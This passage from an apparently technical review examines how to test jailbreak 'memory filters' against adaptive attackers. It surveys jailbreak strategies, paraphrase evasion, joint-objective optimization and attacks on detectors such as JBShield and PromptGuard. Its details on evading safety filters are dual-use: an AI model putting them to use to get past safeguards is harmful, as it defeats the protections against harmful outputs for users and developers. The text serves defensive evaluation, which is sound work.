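These learning speeds are probably somewhat optimistic. Yang and colleagues used only the 992 of 1,050 prompts that the detector had already flagged as unusual. The updates and the test both left out attacks that looked ordinary to the detector, and such a system would have the most trouble learning from those.

A tester could combine a learning curve with a held-out test. The memory would start with examples of every attack family except one, and the tester would measure how well the filter detects that family with zero, one, five and 25 examples of it stored. The result with zero examples shows how well the filter generalizes from other families, and the later results show how fast it learns. Chang's team started with an empty memory, so their test did not measure generalization from other families.

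### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng's team ran the most systematic version of this test. They made an altered form of each of six jailbreak strategies, to imitate attackers who change a known method after a developer blocks it.

| Strategy | Form that the defender saw | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the prompt until it works | Also translates or misspells words and inserts random characters |
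| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
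| Cipher | Encodes the request with a simple cipher or number codes | Uses Morse code |

The researchers applied each strategy to three sets of 100 harmful requests. They used the first set to produce attacks that the defender could learn from, the second for the main test, and the third to test the altered form of the strategy. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defense could not succeed just by remembering the request, although in the main test it could still recognize the strategy. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, all behind the guard model Llama Guard 2.

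Each defense saw between one and 25 successful attacks per strategy. The five defenses used these attacks, along with the 1,000 model-written imitations of each strategy, in different ways:

- **Guard fine-tuning** continued the training of the guard model on the attacks and on harmless prompts.
- **Regex** had a language model write text-matching patterns for the attacks.
- **Embedding** trained a simple classifier on the prompts' embeddings.
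- **Guard few-shot** retrieved the five most similar attacks and showed them to the guard model.
- **Defense prompt** added a short safety reminder to the user's prompt, chosen by its similarity to known attacks.

With one observed example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the forms it had seen and by 93.6% on the altered forms. These reductions are relative, so if half of the attacks had worked before, about 0.2% of the familiar attacks and 3.2% of the altered ones would still work. The defense generalized well, but even these simple changes would have let an attacker keep about 16 times as large a share of the original successes.

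Regex also did very well on the familiar forms, but its performance fell much more on the altered ones, as expected from patterns that match specific text. The embedding classifier also transferred poorly. Guard few-shot, the closest of the five to a memory filter, lost less of its effect on the altered attacks but was weaker overall than guard fine-tuning. These comparisons suggest that classification by a language model transferred to altered attacks better than matching by wording or embedding similarity.

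Adding the 1,000 imitations cut the average attack success rate for guard fine-tuning, the best method, from 12% to about 1.3% across familiar and altered attacks. It roughly halved the rates for regex and embedding. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped guard fine-tuning, though not consistently, and made little difference to the other defenses. Many of the imitations were unfaithful. In one, the encoded text contained a different request from the harmful one it was supposed to contain. A developer who adds such prompts to a memory without checking them may store entries that match harmless traffic.

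All five defenses refused somewhat more harmless prompts than the original system. Guard fine-tuning increased refusals least, but its harmless training and test prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of its advantage may come from adjusting to that collection. Using the same source for training and testing can also inflate detection rates. Testing on a second collection of harmless prompts would have shown how much the shared source mattered here.

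Chen's team later used attacks from this benchmark to test safety context retrieval, which shows the model similar requests with refusals. They stored 100 examples of each attack and tested on another 100 of the same attack. The average success rate over three models fell from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key and from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM. In a separate test, they ran PAIR against a store that began with plainly worded harmful requests, and PAIR's success rate fell from 33.3% to 15.9%. This is closer to a held-out test, and it shows that undisguised examples can help against a disguised attack.

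Neither study tests an attacker who responds to the updated defense. Peng's team chose the altered forms of the attacks in advance and used the same ones against every defense. The one obvious adjustment was to many-shot jailbreaking, which the original guard always blocked. The researchers added a line to each example telling the guard that the message was safe, and the attack then got through. Peng's team also warned about attackers who know how a rapid-response system works, but Chen's later experiments don't test this.

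### When the attacker can choose among prompts

Suppose the company's filter blocks 95% of the prompts from every held-out family. This would be good evidence that its memory generalizes to attacks that other people made for other purposes. It would also give the company some reason to expect protection when a new jailbreak spreads online and users copy it.

An attacker with a copy of the filter, however, can test prompts on a private machine and discard every one that the filter would block. Suppose one in 20 prompts from a new family passes the filter, and one in ten of those gets the harmful help from the chatbot. Each prompt then has a 0.5% chance of working. If the prompts succeed or fail independently, 600 of them give a 95% chance of at least one working attack. The attacker would need to send only about 30 of them to the live service, far below the limit of 1,000 queries per harmful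 request in the company's threat model.

Near-copies tend to pass or fail together, so a real attacker might need more prompts than this, or a more varied set. But this attacker only generates prompts and discards most of them. An attacker who also rewords each prompt to lower its similarity score may need far fewer, if the jailbreak still works after rewording.

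## Testing with paraphrases

To get past a memory filter, attackers often start by rewording a jailbreak that already works. The new wording can lower the similarity score without changing the harmful request. Rewording takes little skill or money, because a language model can produce thousands of versions.

### Four kinds of rewording

The word "paraphrase" covers both small and large changes. The table shows four, applied to a harmless prompt: "You are a travel guide. Plan a day in Rome for a family."

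| Kind | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|
| Synonym swap | "You are a tour guide. Arrange a day in Rome for a family." |
| Sentence rewriting | "A family has one day in Rome. As their guide, what would you have them do?" |
| Restructuring | "Fill in this table. Columns: time, place, reason. City: Rome. Travelers: a family." |
| Translation | "Sei una guida turistica. Organizza una giornata a Roma per una famiglia." |

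Synonym swaps get past filters that look for fixed phrases, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Embedding filters should catch more of these swaps, since embeddings depend more on meaning than on exact words. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested this indirectly by planting documents that a search system would retrieve for particular questions, then rewording the questions. On most of the 11 collections, the planted document still ranked in the top five more than 90% of the time, but on two the rate fell to 68% and 44%. A single rewording therefore often leaves an embedding match intact.

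Restructured prompts are harder to catch. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on embeddings and normally blocked a prompt when its estimated probability of harm reached 0.25. At that threshold, the system caught every GCG prompt and, after decoding, every Base64 prompt. To get the best detection of DrAttack's restructured prompts, they had to lower the threshold to 0.03, which they warn may block more harmless prompts. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another filter, which blocked most prompts that openly told the model to ignore its rules but let through many more that looked like ordinary questions.

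How well a filter catches translated attacks depends on the language and the embedding model. MAAG's memory missed nearly all attacks in Zulu, while the English memory built by Alanova's team still caught most template attacks translated into three major languages. Testers should report results for each kind of rewording separately, because a filter that catches attacks reworded with synonyms may miss those reworded in other ways.

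### A store of AI-written text

Researchers had already studied rewording against a very similar defense, designed to catch AI-written text such as essays and fake news. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) first built a paraphraser called DIPPER, trained on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. A user can set how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the text. At its strongest settings, it cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a well-known detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

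As a defense, Krishna's team then proposed that the company running the language model store everything the model writes. When a teacher, say, submits a suspicious essay, the system finds the most similar stored text and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. When the system measures similarity with embeddings, this is the basic rule of a memory filter, applied to the model's past outputs instead of past attacks. The team also tried BM25, a standard search method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

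The table shows the share of heavily paraphrased texts that each version caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written texts. The texts were answers of about 300 tokens, written by the language model GPT2-XL.

| Store | Embedding search | Word search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers from the same model | 87.7% | 97.8% |
| 9,000 answers from three models | 75.4% | 95.2% |

Word search did better, probably because paraphrases keep names, numbers and other rare words. With a store of one million texts, it caught 98.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on books and 90.0% in one based on Wikipedia. With 15 million texts, it still caught 97.3% and 80.4%. But when Krishna and colleagues cut the paraphrases to 20 words, the system caught fewer than a quarter of them.

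All of these tests used a single paraphrase of each text. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker could generate many paraphrases and pick one that escaped detection, but only with access to the detector. The store is private, so outsiders can't rebuild the detector, and the company can limit queries or serve only verified users. Many memory filters lack this privacy because they draw on public collections of jailbreaks. Krishna's team expected that repeatedly paraphrasing a paraphrase would cause "excessive semantic drift", moving the text too far from its original meaning.

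### Five rounds of paraphrase

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested repeated paraphrasing against a detector that stores a language model's outputs. The detector's database held 1,000 passages by the model OPT-1.3B, and the test also included 1,000 passages by people, all about 300 tokens long. The paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote each stored passage five times, each time working from the previous paraphrase.

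After one round, the detector still caught almost all the passages, as Krishna's team had found. After five, its accuracy had fallen below about 60%. It fell close to 50% when the attacker could see the detector's scores and chose the lowest-scoring version of each passage from the five rounds. If accuracy here counts the human passages too, a detector that correctly labels nearly all human text catches only about a fifth of the AI passages at 60% accuracy, and almost none at 50%.

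The attack succeeds only if the text still says the same thing. Sadasivan's team asked paid raters, three per passage, to compare 20 passages with their paraphrases. The raters judged that DIPPER had kept all or most of the information in 70% of cases after one round and 61% after five. The decline was uneven, with a high of 80% after the fourth round, as one might expect from such a small sample. Raters judged that most of the information was gone in none of the cases after one round and in 17.5% after five.

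A paraphrase can greatly change a text's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, surgeons remove a boy's appendix, but in DIPPER's version they remove "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths". This change would matter to someone who needs accurate text, though it might not matter to a plagiarist.

As an automatic check, the researchers also paraphrased 200 passages that each contained the answer to a question, and tested whether another language model could still find it. The score fell only from 97% to 95.5% after five rounds of paraphrasing. But their instructions gave this model the correct answer and asked only whether it matched the one in the passage, so a model biased toward answering yes would score well even on damaged text.

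The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the cause of the retrieval failures was still unclear. Repeated paraphrasing may have destroyed the original meaning, or preserved it in words that the search could not match. The human ratings can't show which happened, because they cover passages from a separate experiment on watermarks. Ratings of the passages that escaped retrieval would have been more useful.

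For jailbreaks, the tester can check more directly, by sending the reworded prompt to the chatbot and seeing whether it gives the same harmful help. The attacker also has more freedom than a plagiarist, because only the request has to keep its meaning. The role-play story or other disguise around it can change completely, as long as the new one also works.

### GuardrailAgent's paraphrase test

Few studies have directly measured whether rewording a jailbreak gets it past a store of past jailbreaks. Jaiswal and colleagues tested such a store on 74 jailbreaks they had collected or written by hand, and about 25% to 30% still worked on the larger models they tried. However, they did not reword stored attacks to evade the store. Chang and colleagues' 2026 test of GuardrailAgent came closer to being adaptive.

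They began with 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at the model ChatGLM3-6B. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, replaced words in each prompt with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. After each round, they measured the prompt's similarity to the stored jailbreaks and stopped once it fell below the retrieval threshold. They then sent the prompts that fell below the threshold through the rest of the input check, which looks for known attack methods.

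| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored below the retrieval threshold | At least 6.9% | 16.1% (232) |
| Passed the whole input check | 6.9% (about 99) | 3.3% (48) |
| Also obtained harmful help | 4.9% (about 71) | 1.4% (20) |

Rewording therefore reduced the attacker's overall success by more than two thirds. Chang's team suggest that making a prompt less similar to known jailbreaks may also remove the features that make it work. If this is true in general, memory filters would be much more effective, because a jailbreak reworded enough to get past the filter would no longer work.

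The figures partly support this explanation. Of the original prompts that passed the input check, about 71% worked on the model, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. But the two groups contain different prompts, so some of the gap may come from which prompts passed.

The test's design explains much of the rest. The search optimized only for a lower similarity score and stopped once the score crossed the threshold. It never used the result of the second check or the model's reply. The second check caught 184 of the 232 prompts, which is unsurprising because swapping synonyms doesn't change the attack method. Tramèr's team had found the same kind of error in tests of image defenses, where a higher score on the attack's objective did not always mean a better attack.

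The test also reworded prompts that had already succeeded, and some of them then failed. About 99 of the originals passed the whole input check, so they must have scored below the threshold from the start. If the procedure had left them alone, at least that many prompts would have passed afterwards, but only 48 did. A real attacker would keep any prompt that already worked and reword only the others. Someone who sent both versions of every prompt would have succeeded with between 4.9% and 6.3% of them, depending on how far the two sets of successes overlap. Rewording could not have lowered this attacker's success rate and might have raised it slightly.

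Another experiment in the same paper suggests that synonyms were a poor choice. Chang and colleagues added fixed instructions to the end of each jailbreak to try to confuse the agent that runs the input check. The instructions did not confuse the agent, but the most elaborate addition lowered the detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%. About 14% of the prompts got through, twice as many as without it and four times as many as in the synonym test. The researchers attribute this mainly to the extra text, which made the prompts less similar to stored attacks and known methods. They counted only detections, so nobody knows how many of these prompts would still have worked.

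The paraphrase test is good evidence that blind synonym swapping is a weak attack on GuardrailAgent, but it gives little support to the idea that evading a memory filter generally ruins a jailbreak. Testing that idea would require sending the reworded prompts to the model with the filter turned off. If they worked much less often than the originals, the rewording itself had damaged them.

### Designing a fair test

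A fair paraphrase test of the example company's filter would begin with jailbreaks that work on the chatbot when the filter is off, because the filter may miss a larger share of these than of all prompts. When Chang's team looked only at prompts that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent's input check missed 13.7% of them, twice its miss rate for all prompts.

The tester then generates rewordings of all four kinds and discards those that no longer make the same request. The screening method can determine the test result. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), which studies paraphrasing in a different setting, treats a paraphrase as poor if its embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.80 with the original. Suppose the company's tester applied this rule to rewordings of stored attacks, using the filter's own embedding model. The filter's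 threshold is also 0.80, so any rewording it misses has a similarity of 0.80 or less to its original, and the screen would discard practically all of these. The filter would then get a near-perfect score even if it could not recognize reworded attacks.

Other automatic screens can also be too strict. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) generates 20 rewordings of each of its persona prompts. Each rewording must score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings, and be within 10% of the original's length. These rules work for synonym swaps, but they would probably exclude most restructured prompts and translations.

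A better method is to have a language model judge whether the paraphrase still makes the same request, and to check a sample of its decisions by hand. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used a similar method to study how guard models react to paraphrased replies. When its judge called two sentences from a standard collection equivalent, it was right more than 90% of the time. The study also included two sets of paraphrases that people had written and verified. But the same small model wrote and judged the automatic paraphrases, so it may have approved its own mistakes. Jailbreak testers should use separate models for writing and judging, and ask whether the new prompt seeks the same harmful help, even if it disguises the request differently.

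The tester should look among the rewordings that survive this screen for ones that both pass the filter and work on the chatbot. Pushing the similarity score lower than necessary doesn't help, because under the basic rule a prompt at 0.79 passes just like one at 0.50, and it may keep more of what made the original effective. The tester could also use each result to guide the next rewording, as in the optimized attacks of the next section.

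The tester counts a request as broken if any version of it works, including the original, so that failed versions don't dilute the result. *Guarding the Meaning* uses a similar measure, the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the guard model's decision. Running the same rewordings with the filter off shows how many attacks the filter stopped and how many would have failed anyway because of the rewording.

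### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A small chance of success per prompt can become a large one over many prompts. Let p be the chance that a single try produces a working attack, and n the number of tries. If the tries are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
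|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |

The last row takes the success rate from GuardrailAgent's paraphrase test and assumes that every try at every request has the same independent chance of success. That assumption is unlikely to hold, because rewordings of one prompt tend to fail together.

Results from Sadasivan and colleagues show how large the error can be. In a separate experiment, they attacked OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large, a detector trained to recognize AI-written text, with a small paraphraser that rewrites one sentence at a time. They made several paraphrases of each passage and kept the one with the lowest detection score. The prediction in the table is the detection rate for one paraphrase raised to the power of the number of tries.

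| Passages | Caught after one paraphrase | Tries | Predicted with independent tries | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 92.5% | 10 | 46% | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, medicine | 60.6% | 5 | 8% | 45.2% |
| OPT-1.3B, news | 47.9% | 5 | 3% | 24.4% |

The extra tries helped much less than the formula predicts, but they still helped a lot. In the first row, the share of passages that escaped rose from 7.5% to 20.8%.

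Differences between requests have a similar effect. Suppose half of the company's 100 harmful requests each have a 2% chance of success per try, and the chatbot never answers the other half. Then 300 tries per request would break about 50 of the 100, but the formula would predict about 95 if the tester used the average chance of 1%. The tester should therefore count broken requests directly and use the formula only for planning.

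A short test can establish little. If 20 independent rewordings of a request all fail, the chance of success per try could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 tries in a row would fail about 5% of the time. An attacker with 1,000 tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed. The company claims that an attacker with 1,000 live queries per request will break at most five of the 100 requests. If all requests were equally hard and the tries independent, this would require each prompt to have a chance of success below about one in 19,500.

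The filter may do little to lower that chance. The attacker discards blocked prompts privately, so every prompt that reaches the live service has already passed. If the filter blocks 99% of rewordings, the attacker has to generate about 100 times as many, which takes computing time but no live queries. The filter makes the prompts actually sent less likely to succeed only if rewordings that pass it work less often than those it blocks. Chang's team proposed this effect, and a tester can measure it by comparing how often each group works on the chatbot with the filter off.

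## Testing with attacks optimized against the filter

In a paraphrase test, each rewording is a separate guess. An optimized attack scores every attempt and uses the scores to choose the next one, so later attempts tend to be better.

A score that shows partial progress can save an attacker many tries. Suppose an attack works only if five features of the prompt are right, and a random rewording has a one in 20 chance of getting each one right. Blind guessing would take 20⁵, or 3.2 million, tries on average to get all five right. If the score rises whenever one more feature is right, the attacker can fix them one at a time, at about 20 tries each, or 100 in total. Real features of a prompt affect one another, so an actual search saves less. Nasr and colleagues point out that a search is essentially random if its only feedback is whether each attempt worked.

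*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes a simple attack that adds a string of characters to a jailbreak template, changes part of the string at random, and keeps a change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". With templates adjusted to some of the models, the attack had a 100% success rate on twelve models, including GPT-4o. None of these models had a memory filter in front of it.

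A tester can sometimes skip the search. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defense for systems that look up documents before answering. One of its checks looked for planted documents that repeated the user's question word for word, and an attacker could defeat it by leaving the question out. A memory filter may have equally simple gaps. For example, if its embedding model cuts off long prompts, the filter doesn't check the end of them. A tester should try such gaps first, because real attackers are most likely to find attacks that need no computing power or expertise.

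### The joint objective

A working attack has to pass the filter and obtain harmful help, so the search has to aim for both. Write s(x) for the prompt's highest similarity to any stored attack, τ for the threshold, and r(x) for a judge's score, from 0 to 10, of how fully the chatbot's reply gives the requested help. The attacker's problem is then

maximize r(x) subject to s(x) ≤ τ

Many search methods need a single number to improve, so the tester can turn the condition into a penalty:

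maximize r(x) − λ · max(0, s(x) − τ)

The weight λ sets how much reply quality the search trades away to bring the prompt's similarity closer to the threshold. The penalty is zero for any prompt that passes the filter, because lowering its similarity further has no benefit.

The table shows four invented prompts for one harmful request, with a threshold of 0.80 and a λ of 100. The reply score is the score the chatbot's answer would get with the filter off.

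| Prompt | Highest similarity | Reply score | Joint score | Result with the filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak | 0.93 | 9 | −4 | Blocked |
| Known jailbreak, lightly reworded | 0.83 | 9 | 6 | Blocked |
| New disguise | 0.78 | 8 | 8 | Working attack |
| Vague question on the same subject | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | Passes, but gets no harmful help |

A search that optimizes only for the best reply picks one of the first two prompts. The filter blocks it, and the tester may conclude that the filter withstood a strong attack. A search that optimizes only for the lowest similarity picks the vague question, which passes. A tester who counts only whether prompts pass would then call the filter useless. One who also reads the reply might conclude that evading the filter ruins the jailbreak. Both searches miss the working attack in the third row.

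Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent against each half of the objective but never against both together. The optimized attacks in their main test were designed only to get a harmful reply, and those in their paraphrase test were designed only to lower the similarity score.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The closest precedent from image research is Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a defense by Papernot and McDaniel. It stores the features of every training picture, the numbers the picture produces inside a neural network. For a new picture, it finds the 75 nearest stored pictures at each of four layers and chooses the most common label among these 300 neighbors. It also computes a credibility score, which is low when the neighbors disagree more than they do for ordinary pictures. A developer can reject pictures with low credibility.

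Projected gradient descent doesn't work directly on this system. A stored picture either is or isn't among the 75 nearest, so a tiny change to the new picture usually changes no votes and the gradient is zero. Papernot and McDaniel tested an attacker who knew about the defense. They chose one picture from another class and altered the attacked picture to move its first-layer features toward those of the chosen picture, assuming its features in later layers would move the same way. With each pixel allowed to change by up to a fifth of its range, accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.8% to 88.9%.

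Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the hard vote with a smooth approximation. For a stored picture at distance d, it is

vote = 1 / (1 + e^(4(d − η)))

Here η is the typical distance from a picture to its 75th nearest neighbor. A stored picture's vote is close to 1 well inside this distance, close to 0 well outside it, and changes gradually in between. Suppose η is 1 and the attacker reduces a picture's distance to a stored example of the wrong class from 1.5 to 1.2. The hard vote stays at 0, but the smooth vote rises from 0.12 to 0.31, so the attacker can tell that the change helped. Under the same pixel limit, the attack using the smooth vote cut accuracy to 17.4%. With a limit of 0.3 of the range, accuracy fell to zero.

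Other attacks soon did better. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to imitate the neighbor vote, then used that network's gradients to alter the pictures. The attack cut accuracy to about 6%, with less than half the total change to the pictures that Sitawarin and Wagner's attack made.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, then found that their earlier attack chose η and a set of stored pictures to move toward only at the start, and that these choices became outdated as the attacked picture moved. Their new attack recalculated both regularly and tried several starting points. It succeeded on all 100 test pictures against every neighbor-based defense they tried, with smaller changes than the earlier attack. It needed an average change of 1.75 to fool Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, compared with 1.40 for an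 ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. The stored examples therefore made the network somewhat harder to fool, but adversarial training helped much more.

The credibility score was harder to defeat. Pictures that reached the maximum score had been changed by an average of 4.03, which people could easily see and which made the pictures look more like the wrong digit. This hinders an attacker who wants to alter a picture unnoticed, but a jailbreak can look as strange as the attacker likes, so a memory filter gets no similar protection.

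In one respect, the basic rule of a memory filter is easier to attack than a vote, because the similarity score already changes gradually with the embedding and the attacker doesn't need a smooth approximation. But the lesson from 2020 still applies. Suppose a prompt has a similarity of 0.86 to one stored attack and 0.84 to another. A search that tries to lower only the first score might bring it down to 0.75, while the filter still blocks the prompt because of the second. The attack should recalculate the highest similarity after every change, which takes almost no time for the example company's 2,000 entries. Changing the embedding is harder for text than for pictures, because the attacker can't adjust a word slightly like a pixel.

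### HiddenDetect and JBShield

GCG partly solves the problem of changing text in small steps. It uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token in a string at the end of the prompt, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. This requires access to the language model's internals. Researchers have adapted GCG to attack two detectors that work somewhat like memory filters. Both compare a prompt's hidden states with stored reference directions, which are lists of numbers that point from one kind of prompt or response toward another.

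HiddenDetect stores a direction associated with refusals and flags a prompt if its hidden states have a high cosine similarity to it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* attacks it by minimizing

(1 − λ) · (loss for the harmful reply) + λ · (similarity to the refusal direction)

With HiddenDetect's threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the attack obtained harmful replies for 81% of prompts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, and HiddenDetect caught almost none of the attacks. The paper reports combined success rates of 78% and 90%.

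It calculates these rates by multiplying the share of prompts that jailbreak the model by the share that escape detection. This causes little error here because nearly every prompt escaped detection, but it could cause a large error in other cases. If half the prompts jailbroke the model and only the other half escaped detection, the product would be 25% even though no attack worked. A tester should instead count the prompts that both jailbreak the model and escape detection.

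JBShield stores two directions. The "toxic" direction points from harmless prompts toward harmful ones, and the "jailbreak" direction points from plainly worded harmful prompts toward jailbreaks. The detector flags a prompt only if it scores above the threshold on both. JBShield's designers reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B but did not describe that attack in detail. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own attacks on the same model and tried the parts of the objective separately. The table shows the results for 100 harmful requests, though the search did not produce a finished prompt for every request.

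| What the attack optimized | Prompts produced | Working attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusal by the model | 98 | 6 |
| Lower jailbreak score | 100 | 0 |
| Lower toxic score | 94 | 47 |
| Weaker refusal and lower toxic score | 88 | 47 |

A tester who tried only the first two attacks would have thought JBShield was strong. The attack on the jailbreak score evaded the detector within a few steps, but none of its prompts produced a harmful reply.

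Derya and Sunar conclude that the combined attack is the best, with a success rate of 53.4% against 50% for lowering the toxic score alone. But those rates are per prompt produced, and the two attacks did equally well per request. Lowering the toxic score probably also weakened the model's refusal, because the toxic direction and the refusal direction both come from differences between harmful and harmless prompts. A memory filter's embedding model is separate from the chatbot, so lowering its similarity score has no such built-in effect on refusals. An attack on a memory filter is therefore more likely to need an objective that targets both the similarity score and the chatbot's refusal.

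Giving JBShield more examples didn't reliably help. Derya and Sunar rebuilt its stored directions from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 examples of each kind, and the combined attack then worked for 52, 38, 47, 59 and 48 of the 100 requests, respectively. JBShield's second component alters the hidden states of suspicious prompts to make the model behave safely. With this component, the main version of the attack still worked for 27 requests.

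Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. RTV flags the prompt if these 15 numbers, taken together, are unusual for both harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. It did worse than JBShield on some older attacks, catching 58% of PAIR prompts where JBShield caught 77%, and 72% of AutoDAN prompts where JBShield caught 97%.

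The best new attack on RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. RTV may be weaker than these results suggest. Most of the searches used most or all of their 600-step limit, so a longer search might have found more attacks.

The second reason is an apparent error in the attack's formula. One term should pull the 15 numbers toward those of harmless prompts, but as printed it is a constant divided by the squared distance to the harmless prompts, so minimizing it pushes the prompt away from them. In a trial on 20 prompts, the smallest of five weights for this term worked best, as one would expect if the term were hurting the attack. The error may just be a misprint. If the experiments used the printed formula, the 7% is weak evidence of how RTV would do against a correct attack.

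*Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* also proposes a detector, which is closer to a memory because it stores individual harmless prompts. It tracks how the ranking of a new prompt's nearest stored neighbors changes from layer to layer. The paper reports that the detector caught 85% of attacks by someone who knew how it worked. Rankings change in jumps, as the votes in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors do, so gradients can mislead an attacker here too. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also looked strong against its designers' own attack.

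### Search without access to the model

The example company's attacker can't run GCG on the chatbot because the chatbot's internals are private. GCG would also take too many queries. Its usual settings require 256,000 (500 steps of 512 each), and the company allows 1,000 per harmful request. The attacker could instead run GCG on an open model and hope the result also works on the chatbot, or use a search that needs only the chatbot's replies.

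Nasr and colleagues released the broadest study of such searches in October 2025, and it is also in the program of USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They tested twelve defenses with four kinds of search. All four repeatedly propose attempts, score them, select the promising ones, and use these to update the next proposals.

| Kind of search | How it proposes attempts | How it improves |
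|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Calculates which token replacements look promising | Keeps the replacement that scores best |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes an attempt, sees the reply and score, and tries again for up to five rounds | Training makes the model more likely to write attempts like its best ones |
| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight versions at a time | A store of the best and most varied attempts supplies the next round |
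| Human | People write and edit attempts | They study what happened and change their approach |

Nasr's team found gradients unreliable for text and used them on only one defense. The other three kinds of attack work directly with words. In the evolutionary search, a second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, so progress can be measured even when every attempt has failed.

Four of the twelve defenses were detectors. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to distinguish known attacks from harmless prompts, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google service. The team tested them against prompt injection in simulated office and travel tasks. An attack succeeded if planted text made the agent take a particular action, such as sending an email. The attacker saw each detector's verdict and confidence score. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro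 as the agent's model.

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search still succeeded against it in most scenarios. PIGuard and Protect AI roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so part of their resistance came from blocking legitimate work. The median query counts exclude scenarios where the search did not succeed within its limit of 800 queries.

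The results also depended on the agent's model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no detector and 49% to 81% of the time with one. A test that uses an optimized attack therefore also needs a run with the filter off for comparison.

### People against programs

Nasr's team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They wrote prompt injections for 40 challenges without being told which defenses might be in place, and at least one participant succeeded in each challenge.

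In 29 scenarios, the evolutionary search and the human participants attacked the same system. The search succeeded in 20 (69%), and the participants collectively succeeded in all 29. This comparison favors the participants, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a skilled individual, but a large group still found attacks it missed. The language models that drive such searches have improved since 2025, so the gap may now be smaller.

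The competition also shows why success per submission is a poor measure of a defense. On five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenges, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it. A detector that only blocks prompts can't make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practiced.

These results suggest how the company could divide the 1,000 live queries allowed for each harmful request. As before, the tester screens candidates on a private copy of the filter first, so only those that pass use up queries. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they expected several independent runs to do better than one. Five runs of 150 queries would leave 250 for people to try ideas that the program missed. They should know how the filter works and be able to see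 the closest stored attack for each draft.

### How far the results apply to a text memory

No published study seems to have run a strong search with a joint objective against a filter that compares prompts with stored jailbreak texts. Attacks on related systems suggest that such a filter would fail.

The case for testing a memory filter this way is fairly strong. The search loop uses only a score, so it works the same way whether the score comes from a trained classifier or a nearest-neighbor lookup. An attacker with a copy of the memory gets the same kind of feedback that Nasr's attacker got from the detectors. Those detectors had also learned from known attacks, and many of the texts that beat them looked like routine office messages. A store of past attacks would probably have missed those texts for the same reason, since a threshold loose enough to catch them would also block ordinary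 messages.

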